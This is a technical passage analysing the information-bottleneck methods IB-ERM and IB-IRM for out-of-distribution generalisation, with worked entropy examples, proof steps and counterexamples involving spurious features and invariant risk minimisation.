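IB-ERM measures the entropy of the score, before the classifier turns it into a label. The entropy of the predicted labels would not distinguish $X_{inv}$ from $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$, because both predict the same labels in training and so both would have 1 bit. For the same reason, the method depends heavily on the representation being linear. A non-linear representation could compute $\operatorname{sign}(X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu})$, which has 1 bit of entropy and no training error but still misclassifies a cow in extreme desert as a camel.

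The bottleneck principle has a similar difficulty. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that when the label is a function of the input, there are trivial solutions at every level of compression. For example, a summary that copies the label keeps everything relevant and nothing else, whichever features were used to work out the label.

Ahuja and colleagues chose the entropy of the output because their model is linear and the choice simplifies the analysis. Most bottleneck methods for neural networks instead penalise a hidden layer, one of the intermediate stages of the computation. The choice matters because each layer of a deterministic network is a function of the one before, so for discrete values

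$$H(\text{layer } 1) \ge H(\text{layer } 2) \ge \dots \ge H(\text{output}).$$

Limiting an early layer's entropy therefore also limits the entropy of every later layer, but a hidden layer can hold a lot of spurious detail even when the output has low entropy. In the two-feature example, a representation that keeps both features has 1.47 bits of entropy, even if $w$ ignores the landscape and the output has only 1 bit.

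In a purely linear classifier, detail that never reaches the output is harmless. In deep networks, both teams got better results by penalising hidden layers than by penalising the output, even though the theory is simplest for the output. Arpit and colleagues found their penalty ineffective on the last layer but helpful on the first. In their coloured-digit experiments, Ahuja and colleagues found theirs much more effective on the layer just before the output than on the output.

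Another choice is whether to measure entropy within each environment or after pooling the data. Suppose the two features agree 85% of the time in one environment and 95% in another. A classifier that uses both has an average entropy of 1.45 bits within environments and 1.47 bits in the pooled data, so the choice hardly matters in this example.

It can matter much more. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a spurious feature that is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other. Its entropy is 0 within each environment but 1 bit after pooling. In general, for equally weighted environments, the pooled entropy exceeds the average within them by the mutual information between the score and the environment:

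$$H(\Phi(X)) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|}\sum_{e} H(\Phi(X^e)) = I(\Phi(X); E),$$

where $E$ is the environment an example comes from. The IB-ERM objective leaves this term out. It therefore does not penalise a score for revealing the environment, even though differences between environments are often a clue that a feature is spurious. Pooled entropy does include the penalty, and the practical version of the method starts from it.

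### Continuous scores

Halving every weight lowers the differential entropy of the score by 1 bit but leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. The method could repeat this forever, improving its objective without learning anything about the features. Strouse and Schwab avoided this problem by allowing only discrete summaries.

Ahuja and colleagues instead add a small independent noise term $\kappa$ to the score, so that the score's entropy cannot fall below that of the noise. They also keep the lengths of the weight vectors above a fixed positive number, because otherwise the weights would still shrink to zero.

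The noise also restores the link with the bottleneck. For a continuous score without noise, the mutual information with the input is infinite, so it cannot equal the differential entropy. With noise, the only uncertainty left after someone learns $X$ is the noise itself, which gives

$$I(X;\, w \cdot \Phi(X) + \kappa) = h(w \cdot \Phi(X) + \kappa) - h(\kappa).$$

Since $h(\kappa)$ is fixed, minimising the entropy of the noisy score again minimises its information about the input.

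### Setting the risk threshold

In the table, shape alone and landscape alone both have 1 bit of entropy, so only the risk threshold separates them. Any threshold from 0 to just under 10% selects shape. At 10%, landscape alone also meets the threshold, and the two tie. At 50%, a constant meets it too and is selected because it has the lowest entropy, 0.

A spurious feature can also have the lower entropy. Suppose all the cows stand on grass, along with a fifth of the camels. Classifying by landscape alone still gives an error of 10%, but 60% of the pictures now show grass, so landscape has an entropy of only 0.97 bits, against 1 bit for shape. With an error threshold of 10%, IB-ERM therefore selects landscape, even though classifying by shape gives no errors.

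A threshold below the label noise rate $q$ rules out every classifier, because none has a risk below $q$. With a finite dataset, a flexible network may still get its training risk below the threshold by memorising the flipped labels.

The theorem for IB-ERM sets $r_{th} = q$ exactly. This forces every accepted classifier to match the ideal one on essentially all the training data. With a higher threshold, the permitted disagreement depends on the noise. A classifier that disagrees with the ideal one on a share $\theta$ of the data has risk

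$$(1-\theta)\,q + \theta\,(1-q) = q + \theta\,(1-2q).$$

Landscape disagrees with shape on 10% of the pictures, so without label noise, a classifier that uses only landscape has a risk 10 percentage points above the minimum. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the gap is only 5 points, because shape has a risk of 25% and landscape 30%. If the two features also agree 99% of the time instead of 90%, the gap falls to half a point. The threshold therefore has to be most precise when labels are noisy and the spurious correlation is strong. Because the threshold applies to the average risk across environments, a classifier can exceed it in one environment if it does better in another.

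The threshold can be set less precisely in regression with IB-IRM than in classification with IB-ERM. Under the conditions of the regression guarantee, IRM's constraint leaves only the ideal predictor and one that always returns zero. The threshold only has to exclude the second, so any value between the noise variance and the label variance works. IB-ERM lacks IRM's constraint, so the threshold alone has to exclude the unwanted predictors.

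The noise rate is usually unknown, so in practice Ahuja and colleagues replace the threshold with a weighted sum of risk and a penalty. In the two-feature example, suppose the objective is the error rate plus $\nu$ times the entropy in bits. Its value is then $\nu$ for shape alone, $0.1 + \nu$ for landscape alone, $1.47\nu$ for both features, and 0.5 for a constant. Shape alone gives the lowest value for every $\nu$ between 0 and 0.5. This remains true when all the cows stand on grass, because landscape's entropy is then only 0.03 bits lower than shape's, which is too little to offset its 10% error. A threshold ignores any further reduction in risk once it is met, whereas a weighted sum still favours lower risk, but the constant becomes the best choice when $\nu$ exceeds 0.5.

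## Why does it succeed when invariant features determine the label?

In the two-feature example, the zero-error classifier with the lowest entropy ignores the landscape. Ahuja and colleagues extend this result to any number of features, if the invariant features are fully informative and the spurious features arise in a particular way. Invariant features still count as determining the label when labels flip at random with probability $q$.

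The proof is sound for discrete features once one condition is tightened, but for continuous features it has a gap, which a different constraint on the classifier closes.

### Assumptions and result

The setting is again the linear classification model, to which the theorem adds five conditions:

- The invariant features are bounded in training.
- They are strictly separable, meaning that a margin separates them from the true boundary in training.
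- They satisfy support overlap between training and test.
- In every training environment $Z^e_{spu} = A Z^e_{inv} + W^e$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $W^e$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of $Z^e_{inv}$.
- The risk is the error rate, and the risk threshold $r_{th}$ equals $q$.

Under these conditions, every solution of IB-ERM has risk $q$ in every environment, which is the lowest possible worst-case risk. The same holds for IB-IRM, but ERM and IRM fail.

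In the cow and camel pictures, the equation for $Z_{spu}$ would mean that the landscape depends partly on the animal and partly on chance. The matrix $A$ describes how the landscape depends on the animal and is the same in every training environment, while the distribution of $W$ may vary. (The theorem calls $W$ noise, but its proof relies on $W$ being independent of $Z_{inv}$.) The equation restricts only the training data. At test time, the spurious features can take any values, and their link to the invariant features can vanish or reverse.

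As before, ERM and IRM fail because they accept classifiers with a small spurious weight, and these classifiers make errors when the spurious features leave their training range. This argument requires the spurious features to be bounded in training, which follows here from the bounds on $Z_{inv}$ and $W$.

### The proof for discrete features

Suppose every feature takes finitely many values. The objective is then Shannon entropy, which does not depend on the scale of the score. A linear score can group finitely many inputs in only finitely many ways, so a minimum exists.

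The score of any IB-ERM solution can be written as $a \cdot Z_{inv} + s \cdot Z_{spu}$. The proof that $s = 0$ assumes $s \neq 0$ and constructs a better classifier.

1. **The solution agrees with the ideal classifier on all training data.** Since no classifier has risk below $q$ in any environment, an average of at most $q$ requires exactly $q$ in each, and any disagreement with the ideal classifier would add to the risk. This step uses full informativeness and the exact threshold.

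2. **The score splits into an invariant part and noise.** Substituting the equation for $Z_{spu}$ gives
$$a \cdot Z_{inv} + s \cdot (A Z_{inv} + W) = c \cdot Z_{inv} + s \cdot W, \qquad c = a + A^\top s.$$
This step uses the linear form of the spurious features and the shared matrix $A$. If $A$ differed between environments, $c$ would too, and no single classifier could replace the original everywhere.

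3. **Dropping $s \cdot W$ changes no training prediction.** Take an invariant value $z$ whose true label, before any flip, is 1. Every possible noise value $w$ can occur together with $z$, and by step 1 the score $c \cdot z + s \cdot w$ is at least zero for each of them. Averaging over $w$ removes the noise term, because $W$ has mean zero, and leaves $c \cdot z \ge 0$. If the true label is 0, all the scores are negative and so is their average. The classifier with score $c \cdot Z_{inv}$ therefore makes the same predictions as the original.

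4. **Dropping $s \cdot W$ lowers the entropy.** Let $U = c \cdot Z_{inv}$ and $V = s \cdot W$, which are independent. Once $V$ is known, $U + V$ is just $U$ shifted by a known amount, so $H(U+V \mid V) = H(U)$ and
$$H(U+V) - H(U) = I(U+V;\,V) \ge 0.$$
The difference is zero only if $U+V$ and $V$ are independent. But when $U+V$ takes its largest possible value, $V$ must take its own largest value as well. If $V$ is not constant, it doesn't always do so, and hence the two are dependent. The entropy falls strictly.

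The new classifier meets the risk threshold and has lower entropy, so the original was not a solution. This contradiction proves that $s = 0$.

5. **The remaining classifier is right at test.** It uses only $Z_{inv}$ and agrees with the ideal classifier at every invariant value seen in training. By support overlap, those include every value at test, so its risk there is $q$.

For IB-IRM the same argument works, because the replacement classifier has the lowest possible risk in every training environment and so satisfies IRM's constraint.

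In step 3, Ahuja and colleagues choose a convenient sign for each component of $w$ separately. This is not always possible when the components depend on one another, for example when two of them always have the same sign. Averaging gives the same conclusion without that difficulty.

None of the five steps uses strict separability. The theorem includes this assumption to make ERM and IRM fail, because without a margin ERM may avoid spurious weights on its own. The proof also does not compare environments, so a single training environment is enough if it contains all the invariant values that occur at test. IRM's regression guarantee, by contrast, requires many environments.

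The mixing matrix $S$ also does not have to be fully invertible. It is enough that $Z_{inv}$ can be recovered from the input, because the replacement classifier only has to compute $c \cdot Z_{inv}$. The argument also extends to more than two classes, where the label is the class with the highest linear score. Averaging over $W$ then preserves each comparison between the highest-scoring class and the others.

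### An example with eight scores

Let $Z_{inv}$ equal −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the label be its sign. Let $Z_{spu} = Z_{inv} + W$, where $W$ is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. None of the classifiers in this table makes a training error:

| Weights on $Z_{inv}$ and $Z_{spu}$ | Score | Number of values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $2Z_{inv} + W$ | 8 | 3 bits |
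| 2 and 0 | $2Z_{inv}$ | 4 | 2 bits |
| 0 and 1 | $Z_{inv} + W$ | 6 | 2.5 bits |
| 1 and 0 | $Z_{inv}$ | 4 | 2 bits |

Replacing $2Z_{inv} + W$ with $2Z_{inv}$ lowers the entropy of the score by 1 bit. Dropping $W$ from $Z_{inv} + W$ saves less, because different pairs of $Z_{inv}$ and $W$ can give the same score. A score of 1.5 can come from $1 + 0.5$ or from $2 - 0.5$, and −1.5 is ambiguous in the same way. These collisions lower the entropy of $Z_{inv} + W$, but it is still higher than that of $Z_{inv}$ alone.

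Step 4 also explains why the saving equals the information that the score gives about the noise. The score $2Z_{inv} + W$ always reveals whether $W$ was 0.5 or −0.5, which is 1 bit. The score $Z_{inv} + W$ reveals it only half the time, so the saving is half a bit.

The classifier with weights 0 and 1 does not use the invariant feature. It makes no errors in training, but it would mislabel every test input whose spurious feature had the wrong sign. The ERM objective does not rule out this classifier, whereas the IB-ERM objective does.

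### What the noise must be like

The theorem's discrete version requires each component of $W$ to take at least two values. This is too weak for step 4, which requires $s \cdot W$ to vary for every non-zero $s$. Suppose two spurious features are equal in every training picture, perhaps because they measure the same patch of background. Each feature varies, but their difference is always zero. A classifier can put any weight on that difference without changing its training error or entropy, and will then fail if the two features differ at test time.

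The proof requires that, for every non-zero $s$, the quantity $s \cdot W^e$ varies in at least one training environment. The entropy then falls strictly in that environment and does not rise in the others. This condition holds exactly when the sum of the covariance matrices of $W^e$ over the training environments is invertible. Continuous noise with a joint density meets it automatically.

The mean of zero matters because the model has no intercept, so the classifier cannot add a constant to its score. Suppose $Z_{inv} = (z_1, z_2)$ takes six equally likely values. The values (−0.5, 1), (−0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 3) have label 1, and (−2, −1), (−2, −2) and (−2, −3) have label 0. The true label is 1 when $0.1z_1 + z_2$ is positive. The spurious feature is pure noise, equal to 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability.

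The score $z_1 + Z_{spu}$ always gives the right label and has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Any error-free classifier that uses only $Z_{inv}$ must put some weight on $z_2$, so its score has six values and an entropy of 2.58 bits. IB-ERM would therefore use the spurious feature as a substitute for the missing intercept. If the model had an intercept, $z_1 + 1$ would also always give the right label, with an entropy of only 1 bit.

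Requiring the noise to be independent of $Z_{inv}$ is also stronger than requiring it to have mean zero at each value of $Z_{inv}$. Let $Z_{inv}$ be uniform on ±1, ±2 and ±3, and let $Z_{spu}$ equal $Z_{inv}$ except at ±2, where it moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. The noise has mean zero at every value of $Z_{inv}$, so step 3 still works. But $Z_{spu}$ has only four equally likely values, against six for $Z_{inv}$, so its entropy is lower and the entropy comparison now favours the spurious feature.

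The original two-feature example does not satisfy the independence condition either. When shape and landscape agree 90% of the time, the noise has mean zero for both animals only if we write $X_{spu} = 0.8\,X_{inv} + W$. For a cow, $W$ is then 0.2 with probability 0.9 and −1.8 with probability 0.1. For a camel the signs are reversed, so $W$ depends on the animal. The coefficient 0.8 would also change in an environment with a different rate of agreement. IB-ERM still succeeds in this example, as the direct calculation of the entropies showed, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

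### A weaker condition than overlap

The argument uses support overlap only in its last step, so a weaker assumption could replace it. Deng and Jia propose one for their own related method. They assume that every linear classifier of the invariant features with the lowest error on the pooled training data also has the lowest error in every test environment.

Suppose a single invariant feature takes the values ±1 and ±2 in training and ±5 at test. Overlap fails, but every classifier without an intercept that makes no training errors still gives the right test labels, because only the sign of its weight matters. The weaker condition therefore holds. It can also replace overlap in the proof for IB-ERM, because once the spurious weight is zero, the solution is one of the classifiers that the condition covers.

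This result is consistent with the theorem that no algorithm can guarantee success when invariant features take arbitrary new values. That theorem relies on test inputs on which classifiers disagree despite performing equally well in training, and the weaker condition excludes such inputs. Like overlap, the weaker condition is an assumption about future data, so nobody can verify it from the training set alone.

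### Why sparsity does not do the same job

An $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to zero, is a more familiar way to select few features than entropy minimisation. Ahuja and colleagues point out that ERM and IRM still fail with this penalty, because it acts on the observed inputs, where the latent features are mixed together.

Suppose that in the eight-score example the learner observes

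$$X_1 = Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}, \qquad X_2 = Z_{inv} - Z_{spu}.$$

The sparsest error-free classifier uses only $X_1 = 2Z_{inv} + W$, which depends on the spurious feature $Z_{spu}$. Removing that feature requires both inputs, combined as $X_1 + X_2$. The $\ell_1$ penalty is also lower for the wrong classifier. If every score must be at least 1 away from zero, the classifier that uses only $X_1$ needs a weight of 0.67, while any classifier that ignores $Z_{spu}$ needs absolute weights that sum to at least 1.

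The entropy of the score does not depend on how the inputs encode the features. It is 3 bits for $X_1$ and 2 bits for $X_1 + X_2$, so IB-ERM selects $X_1 + X_2$, which uses more inputs.

### Continuous features and the problem of scale

Most of the proof carries over to continuous features, with two adjustments. A continuous variable has probability zero of reaching its exact maximum, so the argument in step 4 has to change. Ahuja and colleagues use a narrow interval next to the maximum instead. A calculation with covariances is shorter and works for discrete features too:

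$$\operatorname{Cov}(U+V,\,V) = \operatorname{Cov}(U,V) + \operatorname{Var}(V) = \operatorname{Var}(V) > 0.$$

Independent variables have zero covariance, so $U+V$ and $V$ cannot be independent.

The other adjustment in the continuous version is to require the invariant features to have a density at test as well as in training. A classifier with risk $q$ may now disagree with the ideal one on a set of values that has probability zero in training, and a test environment that contained only those values would break the guarantee. This set lies inside the training support, where the density is positive, so it has zero volume, and any test distribution with a density gives it probability zero.

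A more serious difficulty is that shrinking the weights lowers the differential entropy without changing any predicted label. Small numbers can carry as much information as large ones if the computer stores enough digits. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) reports a small experiment in which reducing the entropy of a noise-free representation left the training error unchanged until the numbers became so small that rounding interfered.

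To remedy this, they added Gaussian noise to the representation. They chose a variance of $1/(2\pi e)$, about 0.059, because noise with this variance has zero differential entropy, which keeps the entropy of the noisy representation from falling below zero. With this noise, the training error rose as the entropy approached zero.

IB-ERM borrows the noise from the networks of Kirsch and colleagues, but its noise $\kappa$ enters only the entropy term. In their networks, the final classifier receives the noisy representation, so a shrinking signal eventually disappears in the noise and accuracy falls. IB-ERM predicts the label from the noise-free score, so shrinking the score does not reduce accuracy. This is why the continuous version of the theorem also needs its minimum length for the weights.

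### Why a minimum weight length is not enough

The theorem applies this minimum separately to the representation $\Phi$ and the classifier $w$. If $\Phi$ has two or more outputs, the score can still shrink, because $\Phi$ can keep one large output that $w$ gives zero weight while the output that $w$ uses becomes arbitrarily small. The minimum therefore has to apply to the combined weight vector, as it effectively does when $\Phi$ has only one output.

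Even then, the proof has a gap. It replaces the weights $(a, s)$ with $(c, 0)$ and shows that the entropy falls, but it does not show that the new weights are long enough to be an allowed solution. If they are not, the proof does not reach a contradiction.

A small example shows that this can change the outcome. Let $Z_{inv}$ be uniform on the intervals $[-2,-1]$ and $[1,2]$, and let the label be the sign of $Z_{inv}$. Let $Z_{spu} = Z_{inv} + W$, with $W$ uniform on $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The learner observes the features unmixed, and its weight vector must have length at least 1.

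The weights (0.866, −0.5) have length 1 and give the score

$$0.866\,Z_{inv} - 0.5\,(Z_{inv} + W) = 0.366\,Z_{inv} - 0.5\,W.$$

The first term is at least 0.366 in size and the second at most 0.05, so there are no training errors. To find the entropy, note that adding independent uniform noise of width $d$ to a uniform variable of width $L \ge d$ gives a differential entropy of $\ln L + d/(2L)$, in natural units called nats. Here $L = 0.366$ and $d = 0.1$ for each class. The two classes have separate ranges and equal probability, which adds $\ln 2$:

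$$\ln 2 + \ln 0.366 + \frac{0.1}{2 \times 0.366} \approx -0.18 \text{ nats}.$$

The classifier that uses only $Z_{inv}$ with weight 1 has a score uniform over a total length of 2, so its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The method therefore prefers the classifier that relies on the spurious feature. The proof would replace that classifier with (0.366, 0), which has an even lower entropy of −0.31 nats, but this vector is shorter than the required length of 1. Scaling it to that length gives (1, 0) and raises the entropy to 0.69 nats.

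This happens because the two features are almost equal in training, so their contributions nearly cancel when their weights have opposite signs, and a long weight vector can produce a small score. The best solution under this constraint has as much cancellation as possible without training errors. Its weights are about (0.74, −0.67) and its entropy is −1.06 nats. At test, an input with $Z_{inv} = 1$ and $Z_{spu} = 1.2$ already gets the wrong label, although $Z_{spu}$ can be 1.1 in training at the same $Z_{inv}$.

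Adding the noise $\kappa$ does not fix this. If $\kappa$ is uniform on $[-0.05, 0.05]$, the noisy score for the weights (0.866, −0.5) lies in a set of total length 1.13, so its entropy is at most $\ln 1.13 \approx 0.12$ nats. The entropy for (1, 0) is still at least 0.69 nats.

The published proofs assume at least two invariant features, but the failure also does not depend on having only one. Suppose $Z_{inv}$ has a second, independent coordinate, perpendicular to $w^*$ and uniform on $[-1, 1]$. An error-free classifier that ignores the spurious feature must then give the original coordinate a weight of at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, so its entropy is at least $\ln \sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ nats, still more than −0.18.

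### A minimum margin closes the gap

Requiring every training score to be at least some fixed distance $\mu > 0$ from zero avoids the cancellation. This constraint does not depend on the observed labels, so randomly flipped labels do not violate it.

The replacement step now preserves the constraint. For an invariant value $z$ with true label 1, the original score satisfies $c \cdot z + s \cdot w \ge \mu$ for almost every noise value $w$. Averaging over $w$ gives

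$$c \cdot z + s \cdot \mathbb{E}[W] = c \cdot z \ge \mu.$$

For true label 0, the same argument gives $c \cdot z \le -\mu$. The replacement is therefore allowed and has strictly lower entropy, with or without $\kappa$, so every solution has $s = 0$. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

IB-ERM succeeds partly because strict separability ensures that at least one classifier meets the constraint. If the training values of $Z_{inv}$ lie at least a distance $\delta$ from the true boundary, multiplying the ideal classifier by $\mu/\delta$ makes its score large enough. The constraint also prevents the weights from shrinking to zero, since arbitrarily small weights on bounded features cannot produce a score of size $\mu$.

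With $\mu = 1$ in the example, the classifier (1, 0) already meets the constraint and keeps its entropy of 0.69 nats. The smallest score from (0.866, −0.5) is 0.316, so its weights have to grow by a factor of about 3.16. That raises its entropy to 0.98 nats and reverses the ranking. The weights (0.74, −0.67) produce training scores arbitrarily close to zero, so scaling them can never satisfy the constraint.

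The guarantee still assumes exact minimisation, and with continuous features a small spurious weight can raise the entropy only slightly. In the same example, the weights (0.91, 0.1) also satisfy the margin constraint. Their entropy is 0.713 nats, only 0.02 above the minimum, so an optimiser that stopped that close could leave the spurious weight at 0.1. If $W$ varied ten times less, the same spurious weight would add only about 0.002 nats. In the discrete example, even the smallest spurious weight adds at least half a bit.

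## Why does it fail when invariant features are only partly informative?

The IB-ERM guarantee requires that no classifier has a risk below the label noise rate $q$. This condition fails when the invariant features are only partially informative, because the spurious features then carry information about which labels flipped. A classifier that uses them can have a risk below $q$ and so meet a risk threshold of $q$.

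### A copy of the label

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the failure with a label that depends on two invariant features:

$$Y = X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus N, \qquad X_{spu} = Y \oplus V.$$

All the variables are 0 or 1, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin tosses. Without noise, the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The noise $N$ flips a quarter of the labels, so $q = 0.25$. The spurious feature copies the label after this noise, but the copy is wrong 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time at test.

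| Features kept | Entropy | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 2 bits | 25% | 25% |
| $X_{spu}$ | 1 bit | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 2.88 bits | 10% | 90% |

No risk threshold makes IB-ERM keep the invariant features. At thresholds between 10% and 25%, only representations that include the copy are accurate enough. From 25% upwards the invariant features qualify too, but the copy has lower entropy. At 50% a constant also qualifies and has the lowest entropy. A non-linear representation could compress $X_1 \oplus X_2$ into a single bit, but its entropy would only equal the copy's, and it would qualify only at thresholds of 25% or more.

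IRM's constraint can rule out the copy if the copy's reliability varies between training environments. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in another. When the copy is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so no single predicted probability is best in both. The constraint rules out the copy this way only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities, as cross-entropy does. If the loss is the error rate, predicting the copy's value is the best use of the copy in both environments, so the constraint allows it.

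### Why no threshold helps in regression

The same problem arises in a version of the regression example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*:

$$Y = X_{inv} + \varepsilon, \qquad X_{spu} = Y + \zeta.$$

The three sources of randomness, $X_{inv}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$, are independent and normal with mean zero. Both $X_{inv}$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other, while $\zeta$ always has variance 1. Least squares on the pooled data gives $X_{inv}$ a weight of 0.4 and $X_{spu}$ a weight of 0.6. Its average squared error is 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the ideal predictor, $X_{inv}$ alone.

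A normal variable with variance $v$ has differential entropy $\tfrac12 \log_2(2\pi e v)$, so lower entropy means lower variance. Let $\hat w$ be the least-squares weights and $M$ the average of the matrices $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ over the two environments. A predictor with weights $w$ then has

$$\text{risk} = 0.6 + (w-\hat w)^\top M (w - \hat w), \qquad \text{variance} = w^\top M w.$$

To minimise the variance under a ceiling on the risk, introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and set the gradient to zero:

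$$M w + \lambda M (w - \hat w) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\hat w.$$

The solution is the least-squares predictor multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. When the threshold is 1.5, which is the ideal predictor's risk, the factor is about 0.39 and the weights are 0.16 and 0.23. Shrinking leaves their ratio at 1.5. The factor reaches zero only when the threshold is 3, the average variance of the label, and the predictor then always returns zero.

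Shrinking reduces the damage at test time but does not prevent it. Suppose a test environment fixes $X_{spu}$ at 10, while $X_{inv}$ and $\varepsilon$ each have variance 1.5. The squared error is then about 38 for least squares, 8 for the shrunken predictor and 1.5 for the ideal one. The first two errors grow with the square of $X_{spu}$.

IB-ERM as defined sums the entropies of separate environments, which is not quite the same as minimising the pooled variance. At a threshold of 1.5 this changes the ratio of the weights from 1.5 to about 1.4. It still cannot remove the spurious weight. Write the prediction as

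$$f = u\,X_{inv} + b\,(\varepsilon + \zeta),$$

where $b$ is the spurious weight and $u$ is the sum of both weights. In an environment where $X_{inv}$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $f$ is $\sigma^2(u^2 + b^2) + b^2$, which depends on $b$ only through its square. Raising $b$ slightly above zero therefore adds almost no entropy, but it lowers the average squared error by about $3b$. The predictor can use that slack to reduce $u$, which lowers the entropy. So $b = 0$ is never optimal at any threshold below 3.

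The published proof that IB-ERM fails covers only the case where the risk threshold equals ERM's own risk, which is 0.6 here. Only the least-squares predictor meets that threshold, so IB-ERM and ERM return the same predictor. The calculation above shows that IB-ERM fails in this example at every threshold that excludes the zero predictor.

### Adding the invariance constraint

The remedy that Ahuja and colleagues propose is IB-IRM, which adds IRM's constraint to IB-ERM. In the regression example, the constraint implies that rescaling the prediction must not reduce the error in either environment. This requires $\mathbb{E}[f(f - Y)] = 0$, or

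$$\sigma^2\,(u^2 + b^2 - u - b) + b^2 = 0 \qquad \text{for } \sigma^2 = 1 \text{ and } \sigma^2 = 2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero, so $b = 0$ and $u$ is 0 or 1. This leaves only the zero predictor and the ideal one, and any threshold from 1.5 to just under 3 excludes the zero predictor. Two environments are enough here, although the general guarantee requires more than four when the input has two dimensions.

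The second part of the theorem that introduced IB-ERM's guarantee extends this to any number of features. Besides the conditions of IRM's regression guarantee, it assumes that the label noise correlates with the spurious features in at least one training environment. With a threshold that excludes only the zero predictor, IB-IRM then succeeds, as does IRM, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. (Strictly, ERM's failure also requires that the correlations do not cancel when averaged over environments.)

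Entropy contributes nothing to this result, since the constraint and the threshold already leave a single predictor. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which case applies, because it has both this guarantee and the one for fully informative features.

### An example that needs both

In another of their examples, neither entropy nor invariance is enough alone. The label is $Y = X_{inv} \oplus N$. The spurious features are a copy of the noisy label, whose error rate differs between environments, and a copy of $X_{inv}$, whose error rate is constant. In the table, the label noise is 25%, the error rates for the label copy are 10% and 20%, and the error rate for the copy of $X_{inv}$ is 10%. The loss is cross-entropy in bits, averaged over the two environments.

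| Features kept | Satisfies IRM's constraint | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label copy | No | 1 bit | 0.61 |
| $X_{inv}$ and label copy | No | 1.91 bits | 0.51 |
| $X_{inv}$ and its copy | Yes | 1.47 bits | 0.81 |
| $X_{inv}$ | Yes | 1 bit | 0.81 |
| Copy of $X_{inv}$ | Yes | 1 bit | 0.88 |
| None | Yes | 0 bits | 1 |

The constraint excludes the label copy. When $X_{inv}$ and the label copy are both 0, for example, the label is 1 with probability 3.6% in the first environment and 7.7% in the second. But $X_{inv}$ together with its own copy satisfies the constraint and has the same loss as $X_{inv}$ alone, so IRM can select either. Minimising entropy selects $X_{inv}$ alone. The threshold must be between 0.81 and 0.88 bits, because at 0.88 the copy of $X_{inv}$ qualifies by itself and has the same entropy as the original.

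*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) describes the same limitation of invariance in causal terms. Any set of variables that contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects is invariant. The direct causes are therefore only the smallest invariant set, and even that depends on two conditions on the environments. A copy of $X_{inv}$ is not an effect of $Y$, so invariance does not exclude it, and a second criterion is needed to remove it.

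Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM succeeds in a version of this example with any number of binary features, but the theorem is much narrower than the one for fully informative features. It assumes that the distributions of $X_{inv}$ and the label noise never change, even at test. It also assumes that the learner receives the features unmixed and that its representation can only keep or discard each one. Their overview of results lists a guarantee for IB-IRM in partially informative classification, but this theorem doesn't cover the general linear model with a mixing matrix.

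### Too few environments

IB-IRM also inherits the weaknesses of IRM's constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM can fail when environments do not outnumber spurious dimensions. This happens because a combination of unreliable features can look reliable.

Suppose the label $Y$ is −1 or 1, and there are two spurious features, each with variance 1. In one environment, the first feature has mean $2Y$ and the second is pure noise. In the other environment, the roles are reversed. Each feature alone behaves differently in the two environments, but their sum has mean $2Y$ and variance 2 in both. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is wrong about 8% of the time in either environment. If both features have mean $-2Y$ at test time, it is wrong more than 99% of the time. A third training environment where both features had mean $2Y$ would have shown that the sum is unreliable, because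 the sum's mean there would have been $4Y$.

Such a combination also lowers the risk, so IRM selects it. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors satisfying IRM's constraint use no invariant features and still have lower risk than the ideal predictor in every training environment where the spurious signal is strong enough. They expect complex data to usually have too few training environments, because it has many spurious dimensions.

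Their construction for non-linear representations is harder to detect. It places a ball around the mean of the spurious features in each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and a radius 22% larger than a typical point's distance from the mean, at most about three in $10^{14}$ training points fall outside the balls, according to their bound. The IRM penalty is therefore almost zero, but in a distant test environment nearly every point lies outside the balls and receives the same prediction as under ERM. Adding an entropy term is unlikely to help, because changing the representation of so few training points hardly affects its entropy.

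### A weaker constraint than intended

The practical penalty, IRMv1, has a different problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the full constraint, which allows any classifier on top of the representation, from the linear version that IRMv1 approximates. The linear version checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would reduce the loss.

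In one example, the label is −1 or 1, and the inputs are two noisy copies of it. The first copy, $X_1$, is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The second, $X_2$, is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test. The loss is half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction when $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ | Prediction when $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | Training losses | Test loss |
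|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

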